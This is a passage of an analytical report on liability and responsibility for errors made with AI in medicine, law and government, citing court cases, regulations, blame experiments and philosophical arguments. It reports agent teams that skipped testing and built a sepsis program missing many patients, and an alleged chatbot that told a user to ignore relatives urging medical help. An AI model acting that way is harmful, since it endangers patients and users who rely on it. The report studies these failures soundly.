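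Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have done, and warning users can help a developer's defense. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it could be wrong, and partly because Walters had not shown that OpenAI took less care than it should have. The case was about defamation, and the journalist had not believed the accusation, so it is a weak guide to how a court would treat a patient who was harmed by following medical advice.

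The developer can also argue that the professional's decision caused the harm. Under the learned intermediary rule in American law, a prescription drug manufacturer normally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor. A similar rule for AI would protect developers whenever a doctor stood between the model and the patient. That makes less sense if the doctor has no practical way to evaluate the output. A second person's foreseeable carelessness also doesn't usually relieve the first of responsibility. With more than 2,000 entries in Charlotin's database, developers can foresee that some professionals won't check the output.

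Clients of lawyers face a further obstacle to suing developers, because negligence and product liability law mostly cover physical injury and property damage. Affable Avenue, the company that lost by default because of its lawyer's fake citations, suffered only a financial loss, so it would have had trouble suing a developer even with proof that the model was badly designed.

Consumer protection law avoids many of these problems because the claim concerns what a company told its customers, so nobody has to explain why the model made a mistake. The US Federal Trade Commission used this approach against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its output was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement the commission finalised in 2025. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which had told hospitals that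 its clinical summaries contained fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000. Texas considered that figure probably inaccurate, which Pieces disputed by denying any wrongdoing. Pieces paid no penalty but agreed to disclose how it had calculated its error rates.

### The European rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble mentions AI systems and software supplied over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that go on sale after that date. The 1985 rules still govern older products.

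The directive also addresses several of the obstacles that American patients face. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, so a $100 cap would not apply to such a claim. A doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor. In the blood-thinner case, the vendor could not avoid liability by pointing out that the doctor had approved the dose.

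The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a client whose lawyer cited fake cases or a government that paid for an unreliable report. It also excludes information as such. In *Krone* (2021), a reader was injured after following a newspaper column that mistakenly advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. *Krone* concerned the old directive, but a chatbot's maker will probably argue that a wrong answer is more like the column than like a faulty machine. It seems better to treat a system that produces the advice itself as software, whatever form its output takes, but no court has yet decided this under the new rules.

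A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped some of the people whom the first leaves out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to cover fault-based claims, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Such claims now depend on each country's ordinary law of negligence and contract.

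The AI Act relies on a regulator instead of lawsuits. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers' duties include telling companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious large-scale risks. But developers have no general duty to ensure that answers are correct, and the fines do not compensate injured patients.

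### When no professional stands in between

Much of the developers' defence assumes that a trained person will check the output. In July 2026 a man sued OpenAI over advice he had sought from ChatGPT without involving a doctor. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), he described odd twinges and a tenderness in his groin, and asked whether he should go to hospital. ChatGPT allegedly replied that the tenderness came from his existing gut and pelvic problems and was "not something dangerous", and hours later he had a medical emergency.

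EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes what appears to be the same case and identifies the emergency as a near-fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The complaint alleges negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine. ChatGPT at first told him to see a doctor, but in later conversations it allegedly dropped that advice, suggested specific drugs and encouraged him to ignore friends and family who wanted him to get help. No court has ruled on these allegations.

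Without a doctor involved, nobody has a professional duty to verify the advice. OpenAI's terms give that task to the user, who asked because he lacked the knowledge to answer the question. OpenAI cannot argue that a doctor's decision came between its product and the injury, so the dispute is largely between the company and the man. OpenAI may say that he ignored its warnings, and in many American states a court can reduce his damages if he was partly at fault. But a general warning at sign-up is weaker evidence that the company took care if the system later contradicts it with specific reassurance.

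Florida has made a similar complaint on behalf of the public, and on 1 June it became the first state to sue OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state's central claim is that OpenAI aggressively marketed ChatGPT as safe while it gave users dangerous medical advice, among other harms. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names five OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. Naming Altman is an unusual attempt to hold a particular person at a developer responsible. Later in June, a coalition of state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg Law that OpenAI took their concerns "seriously" and was cooperating (*OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026).

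A state has an advantage over individual users because it has not accepted OpenAI's American terms, which send most disputes to private arbitration and rule out class actions. If Florida wins, the court could order OpenAI to change its product or advertising, which may prevent more injuries than compensating one patient would.

Companies that deploy chatbots are less able to disclaim responsibility for the chatbots' answers. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page on the site that said the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Air Canada refused to pay. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own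 actions.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Although this small-claims decision binds no other court and Air Canada was the deployer, not the developer, the case shows that a company can be held liable for a chatbot's advice even if, as Bertina and Shakeri argue, no human agent is straightforwardly answerable for it.

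Air Canada attempted what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call agency laundering. Their paper *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019) describes this as using a technology to obscure one's own responsibility, which makes it harder for others to demand an account of what went wrong. A company can do this without meaning to deceive anyone. Saying "the algorithm decided" directs attention away from the people who chose the algorithm and chose to use it for that task. In terms of use, by contrast, the developer openly assigns responsibility to the user, but the terms can have a similar effect if the developer relies on them while encouraging the uses they forbid.

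California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies to everyone from the developer to the hospital. It creates no new right to sue, though, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they could not have foreseen the harm, or blame one another, as when a vendor blames a doctor.

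### What the FDA leaves to the doctor

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them, but Congress exempted some software in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must work with medical information and not analyse images or signals such as heart tracings. It must also support a health professional, who must be able to check the basis for each recommendation independently and not rely mainly on the software. A tool that recommends treatments to patients does not qualify.

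The FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets these conditions. The FDA previously expected exempt software to offer several options. It now does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Urgent decisions are harder, because a doctor may have no time to review the software's reasoning.

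The company generally decides for itself whether its product qualifies for the exemption. The vendor in the blood-thinner case might conclude that its tool was exempt because the doctor could see the patient's kidney result. But if the screen did not show that the result was three weeks old, the doctor could not properly review the recommendation, and the tool arguably did not qualify. The FDA might learn of this only after an injury.

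Whether a general-purpose chatbot is a medical device depends largely on what its maker intends it for. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health, its consumer health service, is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Such a statement helps keep a product out of FDA review and limit liability, although the FDA can also consider how the company advertises it.

Congress wrote the exemption, so the FDA cannot fairly be blamed for it if an exempt tool injures someone. But the agency is responsible for how generously it interprets the law and for its choice not to enforce some rules. Both decisions assume that doctors review the tools' recommendations, and the FDA knew that they may not, because its own 2022 guidance discussed automation bias. Exempting low-risk tools on that assumption may still be reasonable, since reviewing every one would delay useful software. The choice becomes harder to defend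 if reports of injuries accumulate and the agency does not reconsider it.

Regulators are much more likely to face criticism than legal liability. People can sue the US government for some kinds of negligence under the Federal Tort Claims Act, but not for decisions that involve policy judgement, even poor judgement. Individual officials are generally immune from such suits over their official work. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should normally not review the FDA's decisions not to enforce a rule.

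The immunity does not apply when an official has no choice to make. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that federal agencies had licensed it without the required test data. The Supreme Court let the case continue because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. Guidance that leaves a class of software unreviewed is much closer to a discretionary choice.

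There is a good reason for the immunity, since a regulator that could be sued over every product it didn't review might review everything and approve very little. But it means that patients' lawsuits will rarely test whether the FDA's assumption about doctors is true. Congress can call officials to explain their decisions, but it usually does so after a scandal. The exemption at least leaves companies open to lawsuits. Mello and Guha explain that federal law blocks some state-court claims over devices the FDA has reviewed, and a company whose tool was never reviewed cannot use that defence.

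### Which human is responsible?

International organisations have tried to settle who is responsible by setting out general principles. In its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, UNESCO states that "an AI system can never replace ultimate human responsibility and accountability". The World Health Organization took a similar position the same year in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health*. Both organisations reject the idea that a machine could take the blame, which few people in these disputes propose, apart from the occasional defendant like Air Canada. The argument is usually over which person or company should answer, and a principle of human responsibility doesn't settle that because it could apply to anyone in the chain.

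UNESCO narrows down slightly who can be responsible. It asks states to ensure that it is always possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an existing legal entity, such as a company. Its definition of human oversight includes public oversight as well as supervision by an individual. These provisions leave room to hold a developer or a health agency responsible instead of the doctor closest to the error, but they give no rule for choosing among them.

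The WHO warns of a diffusion of responsibility in which "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility", and suggests holding everyone involved in developing and deploying the technology responsible together, without first proving fault. This would help patients, who would not have to work out which party made the mistake, but it does not determine who must explain the error or change the process afterwards. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) likewise spreads responsibility across users, developers, institutions and societies. This is a plausible description of who contributed to an error, but a hospital that accepted it would still not know whom to contact.

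Amer and colleagues offer a more practical standard, under which organisations identify accountable people and give them the information, time and authority to challenge a result or suspend the system. They do not accept an approval step alone as a substitute. The developers' policies meet part of this standard. Anthropic answers the question UNESCO leaves open by requiring a qualified reviewer who can change the recommendation. But the reviewer works for the customer and has no say over how Anthropic trains the model.

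## Whom do people blame, and do they feel less responsible themselves?

A company's terms of use can assign responsibility for an error to the user, but jurors, clients and colleagues decide for themselves whom to blame. The user's own sense of responsibility may differ from their judgments. A doctor might feel that the software shared in a decision, and so check its advice less carefully, even though a jury would put all the blame on the doctor.

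### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the person nearest to a failed automated system, who takes the blame despite having had little control over it. The name comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb the force before it reaches the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the operator's expense.

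One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, and an indirect reading suggested there was too much, so the operators shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored a recurring fault and told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

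In 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide but did not charge Uber. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) calls the driver a moral crumple zone because the car's system had also failed to recognise the victim. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures.

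Some professionals who take the blame for an AI error are not moral crumple zones. A lawyer who cites an invented case could have looked it up in minutes. A doctor whose clinic leaves only enough time to approve a system's suggestions is much more like the operators at Three Mile Island. Elish chose accidents that illustrate the pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. Experiments can test whether people blame a human more when a machine is involved.

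### Sharing blame with a machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a bank employee who worked in a team with either an AI system or a second employee. The team had made a mistake with loan applications, and nothing in the story indicated which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant that the first employee was fully responsible. Some judged a fictional employee, while others imagined doing the job themselves.

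| Mistake | Participants | Person judged | Human's share with an AI teammate | Human's share with a human teammate | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 302 | Self | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsified client finances | 602, with the next row | Employee | 64.6 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Wrong file numbers | | Employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
| Unaffordable loans | 296 | Self | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
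| Discrimination | 601, with the next row | Employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| Discrimination | | Self | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

The human's share was 7 to 13 points higher with an AI teammate in every comparison. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose its actions, and in the one experiment that measured this perception, it statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Their beliefs about the AI's capacity for thought and feeling did not explain the effect.

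The shift is consistent, but participants still assigned the AI between 35% and 52% of the responsibility. The scale covered only the human and the AI, so participants could not blame the bank's managers or the company that sold the software. The experiments therefore cannot show whether the human absorbs blame that belongs to those managers or that company, which is the core of Elish's claim. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister their analysis plan.

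In contrast, Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, found that people held the human less responsible and the AI more responsible when the AI did more of the work and the human had less authority. They gave each of 300 adults in China one of three accounts of a legal recommendation that had given too little weight to mitigating information. In the first, the AI only searched for and organised documents; in the second, it drafted a recommendation that the human reviewer could revise; in the third, it did most of the analysis and the human mainly looked for obvious procedural errors. On a seven-point scale, ratings of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87 across the three accounts, while ratings of the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. Because the AI's work and the human's authority changed together, it is unclear which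 mattered more. Liu and Li also could not reconstruct why they had left out 18 other people's records.

The results likely differ because of what participants knew. Liu and Li told them how little the human had done, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues did not specify. People may blame the human by default and adjust once they learn how the work was divided. If so, moral crumple zones arise partly because people don't know who did what, as at Three Mile Island, where the headlines appeared before most readers could have known about the missing gauge. But when people blame the software instead, they are not blaming anyone who can explain the error or compensate those harmed.

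*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) used real money to study punishment, whereas saying that someone is to blame costs a participant nothing. Some participants chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a climate charity. Before choosing, they read advice from a person or from GPT-4, or received none. Another 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point they spent cost the chooser three.

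They spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing people who had chosen selfishly without advice. They spent about a fifth less on people who had followed selfish advice, 4.35 points when a person had written the advice and 4.33 when GPT-4 had. They spent the most, 6.12 points, on people who had chosen selfishly after receiving generous advice.

Participants also divided responsibility between the chooser and the adviser. When the chooser had followed selfish advice, human advisers received 37.8 points out of 100 and AI advisers 35.7, compared with 37.5 and 35.0 for generous advice. These gaps between human and AI advisers come from an exploratory analysis and are too small to matter much in practice. The chooser kept over 60% of the responsibility in each case, which is more important. However, selfishness is deliberate, and people may be more forgiving of a professional whom a tool has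 misled.

### How mock jurors judge doctors

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed in one and a chest abnormality in the other. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

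In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI. The share was 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling participants the AI's false omission rate (the proportion of scans it calls normal that actually show a problem) reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third.

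It is partly reasonable to judge a radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that the AI found, because the AI's finding suggests that the bleed was visible. But a jury sees only the alarm that proved right, not the many false ones, as in Berz's mammogram example. Bernstein suspects that people assume AI is nearly perfect, and says that once they know its error rate, they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it.

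Blame also depends on the order of work. In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people considered a radiologist who had called a scan normal although the AI had correctly flagged a bleed. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault if he or she had read the scan only after the AI, compared with 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after. The radiologist missed the bleed on both readings in the second case, and the patient suffered the same brain damage in each. Jurors presumably gave the radiologist credit for first reading the scan independently. A hospital could therefore adopt double reading for legal protection whether or not it catches more bleeds. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether double reading would also help when the AI has missed the problem.

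In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told 2,000 American adults about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on the dose of chemotherapy. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to Germany, where the opinion of a court-appointed medical expert often decides a malpractice case.

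| Dose given | AI's advice | American adults | German doctors | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Americans rated either dose 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended it. Participants rated a doctor who accepted unusual advice no worse than one who rejected it, although legal scholars had expected the doctor who accepted it to be especially exposed to liability. German doctors, who most resemble the experts in a real case, rated the unusual dose 0.76 points higher if the AI had recommended it.

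The differences are modest, and every average is above the middle of the scale, so participants mostly thought the doctor's decision was reasonable, whatever it was. Tacconelli and colleagues also excluded over 40% of the people who took part, because they didn't finish the survey or failed attention checks. Still, mock jurors in both lines of research favoured doctors who agreed with the AI, which gives doctors a legal reason to agree with it even when their own judgement differs.

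### Do users feel less responsible?

The people who imagined themselves in the bank job took more responsibility with an AI teammate than with a human one. But everyone in those experiments had a teammate, so the experiments didn't test whether people feel less responsible with AI than when they decide alone. Leib and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which people felt that they shared responsibility equally with human and AI advisers. On this evidence, AI users may well feel less responsible than people working alone, but no less responsible than people with a human colleague.

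In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone and had seven seconds to respond to each of ten emergencies. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants a simulated AI blocked some of them as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Participants could also reject every action, but did so less than 2% of the time. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

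Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with more. They also felt they had contributed less to it and known less about the situation. Participants with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another. Apparently, users can lose most of their options and still feel responsible, as long as they have a real choice left. Participants with one action blamed themselves less but did not make up for it by blaming the developer more, so at least some of the responsibility they gave up did not pass to another human.

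The drone participants were not experts and nobody could get hurt, but the result still matters for tools that give a professional a single recommendation to approve. A doctor can always choose another treatment, but if the clinic allows no time to consider one, approving may feel like the only option. The participants with one option also made the best decisions, because the AI never blocked the right action. A design can therefore improve results while weakening the sense of responsibility that is supposed to justify involving a human.

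### Does accountability make people check?

Feeling responsible helps prevent errors only if it leads people to check. Aviation researchers studied this in the 1990s and identified two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. A pilot makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system gave no warning, and a commission error by following a wrong instruction despite contrary evidence. An analyst who pastes in a fabricated citation without looking it up makes something like a commission error.

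In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried to reduce the bias through social accountability, leading people to expect that they would have to justify their performance to others. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) developed the idea with a simulated flight task in *Accountability and automation bias*. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. This suggests that organisations should hold people accountable for accuracy in particular, since people accountable for speed may have less reason to check.

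The result did not hold for professional pilots. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference in a flight simulator. Professionals may gain little from being reminded of a duty they already know about. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation, however, checked it more and made fewer errors. This does not prove that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both.

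More recent medical experiments show that wrong advice can strongly influence trained people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions right to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

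Other trials had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, found that wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were without any advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's lists of possible diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and that much of the benefit disappeared when the lists were biased. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, which tested spoken consultations instead of written cases, also reports signs of overreliance.

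These experiments show that doctors can defer to bad advice, but not that they do so because they feel less responsible. The doctors may have believed that the AI was better than they were. The reason matters because making doctors more accountable for mistakes could make indifferent ones more careful, but it would help less with those who sincerely trust the AI and can't quickly check its advice.

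### Diffusion among AI agents

AI systems may increasingly do the earlier steps in a chain of work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks with software tools, behaves less safely in a team than alone. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

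In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

Teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. The average gap across the five models was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours. This supports diffusion of responsibility as an explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers did not vary the behaviours directly. They also used another Claude model,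 which had access to each run's outcome, to label the behaviours.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close it either. Naming one of the eight agents as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points on average, although the effect varied across models. Combining a safety lead with a written safety specification raised it by 32 percentage points and was the most reliable remedy.

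The explanation was weaker on other tasks. When agents built a news recommender, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on that task, at 3 points. On business proposals, a clear gap appeared mainly with an older model, Opus 4.1. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

Each agent had a narrow task and mostly kept to it, which is normally what a user wants, so we don't need to assume that the agents felt less responsible, or felt anything, to explain the failure. Human teams may fail in the same way when everyone does their own part properly but nobody has the job of testing the whole. In that case the division of work would diffuse responsibility, and appeals to conscience would do little to prevent it.

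### Diluted before the error, concentrated afterwards

The experiments suggest that responsibility is most likely to be diluted before anyone discovers an error, when users have no real choice or each team member leaves the checking to others. Once the harm is known, observers usually put the largest share of blame on the person who made the decision, especially if they don't know how much the AI did or if the AI turned out to be right. A professional can therefore be less inclined to check and still be blamed the most.

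People can blame an individual only if they know who was responsible. A doctor or a lawyer who signs a filing is easy to identify. The public never learned who had put the false citations into Deloitte's Australian report, so the blame stayed with the firm. Most of the experiments have a single named decision-maker or only two parties to blame, so their results probably apply better to medicine and law than to government advice.

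The direction of these effects is more likely to carry over to practice than their size. Real jurors hear expert witnesses, receive instructions from a judge and deliberate together, and any of these could weaken or strengthen the penalty for contradicting an AI. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment received wrong suggestions in 30% of the later cases, and they might soon stop trusting a hospital tool that failed that often. Errors could be harder to catch in a tool that is almost always right, because its users would have little practice at spotting them.

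Evidence on accountability is weakest for the kind of work in which fabricated citations appear. Flight simulator experiments are a poor guide to law firms or ministries, where people have more time to check a source but may face a deadline and think a colleague has already checked it. A more direct test would give lawyers or officials drafts containing invented references, hold some of them individually responsible for the sources and others jointly responsible, and count how many invented references each group caught.

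## Is no one responsible, or are too many people responsible?

Experiments can show whom people blame for an error made with AI, but not whether anyone deserves the blame. Some philosophers think machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Others think many people are usually responsible for the same harm, and the difficulty is holding them accountable. The answer may also differ between a fake case cited in a legal brief and a wrong treatment given in a hospital.

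### Harm that nobody controlled

The debate began with Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone meets these conditions. The instructions tell the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for what happens in normal use and the manufacturer answers for defects.
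3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works. The manufacturer cannot predict what it will do in a given situation, and the operator cannot fully control it.
4. It would therefore be unjust to hold either of them responsible for what it does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work. Some harms will therefore have no one responsible for them.

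One of his examples is an office lift that learns the building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift has not malfunctioned, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

A language model in a law office only partly fits step 3. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so it doesn't change between one brief and the next. But Matthias also relies on the fact that engineers cannot directly read what a neural network has learned and have to infer it from tests. That is largely true of language models, and it is why no developer can predict which citation will be false.

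The argument still fails for the lawyer. In a footnote, Matthias considers a "trivial solution", in which a human expert verifies each output and takes responsibility for it. He rules it out because his example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If an expert were available, he says, nobody would need the machine. That is wrong for lawyers, who use language models to save time even though they can check the results. The lawyer controls whether the brief is filed. The lawyer may not know that a particular case in it is fake, but ignorance excuses only people who had no reason to know, as in Duff's example of the vase behind the door. Lawyers have good reason to check, because more than 2,000 such incidents are on record.

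The argument holds better for some clinical recommendations. Suppose a tool combines hundreds of measurements to estimate which patients will develop sepsis in the next few hours. A doctor can compare its warning with the patient's appearance and history, but cannot repeat the calculation, and waiting for symptoms would make the early warning useless. Matthias says that human supervision is impossible when a machine has more information than its operator or works too fast. The doctor can ignore the tool but doesn't know enough to judge when to ignore it.

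*The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making* (Munch, Mainz and Bjerring, 2023) describes the usual reply to Matthias, which traces responsibility back to an earlier decision, such as the choice to install the tool. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. A hospital could likewise be responsible for installing a tool that it knew would miss three cases in a hundred. Matthias dismisses error rates because they guarantee nothing about any single case. That seems too quick, because we can at least expect a hospital to justify a known risk that it accepts on its patients' behalf. But tracing responsibility back leaves nobody to blame if the hospital tested the tool properly and had good reason to use it.

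Whether that leaves a gap depends on the definition. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024), a survey of the debate, discusses a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. On that definition, there is a gap if something that can act but cannot bear responsibility does something, nobody else is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. Floods and landslides don't count, because no agent causes them. There is also no gap if the sepsis tool misses a case that a careful specialist would have missed too, because the specialist would not have been responsible either. A gap arises only if a tool that the hospital had good reason to trust makes an error that would be negligent in a human and that the doctor could not have noticed. This can happen, but it didn't in the blood-thinner case, because the vendor could have made its tool check the date of the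 kidney test.

Da Silva defines a gap more broadly, as a mismatch between how much responsibility people can properly bear and how much seems due. By this definition, a gap can exist even when several people are partly responsible, for example when minor faults by each of them led to a disaster with enormous damage.

### Abundance instead of a gap

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that harm caused by AI leaves too many people responsible, in the sense of being answerable for it. On his account, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong.

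Kiener starts from Bernard Williams's case of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver shrugged this off as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, most people would find him callous. Kiener thinks the best explanation is that the driver owes the parents an answer, even if he can only say that he took care and failed. Kiener admits that this doesn't prove his view. Someone could reply that the driver should show sympathy and regret without being responsible for anything.

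If Kiener is right, the engineers, testers, regulators, managers and users behind a harmful AI system will often all be answerable for what it does. Involving more people doesn't reduce anyone's responsibility, because responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be divided among them. A patient who fell after the hip-surgery guidance cut her home visits could demand an explanation from the analyst, the manager, the agency and the companies behind the tool. Kiener sees a dilemma, because it isn't feasible to hold everyone answerable, but it would be arbitrary and unjust to single out a few.

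The dilemma is less severe than Kiener suggests. He accepts that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. Choosing someone by a rule that everyone knew beforehand isn't arbitrary either, and American lawyers know that they vouch for what they sign. A more serious problem is that Kiener leaves aside responsibility for omissions, although much of what goes wrong in these chains is people failing to check. The manager contributed by sending the draft forward, but it is less clear what Kiener would say about a colleague who had time to read the draft and didn't.

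One objection is that a duty to explain is not blame, so there could still be a gap in blame. Kiener replies that anyone who believes in gaps must show why we would need blame once everyone involved has to answer. He still allows for blame if their answers reveal that someone was at fault. His reply is convincing for the sepsis tool, because a family that gets a full explanation and compensation may not need anyone to blame. It is less convincing for a lawyer such as Feldman, who gave the court several explanations and went on citing fake cases.

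### Does AI add anything new?

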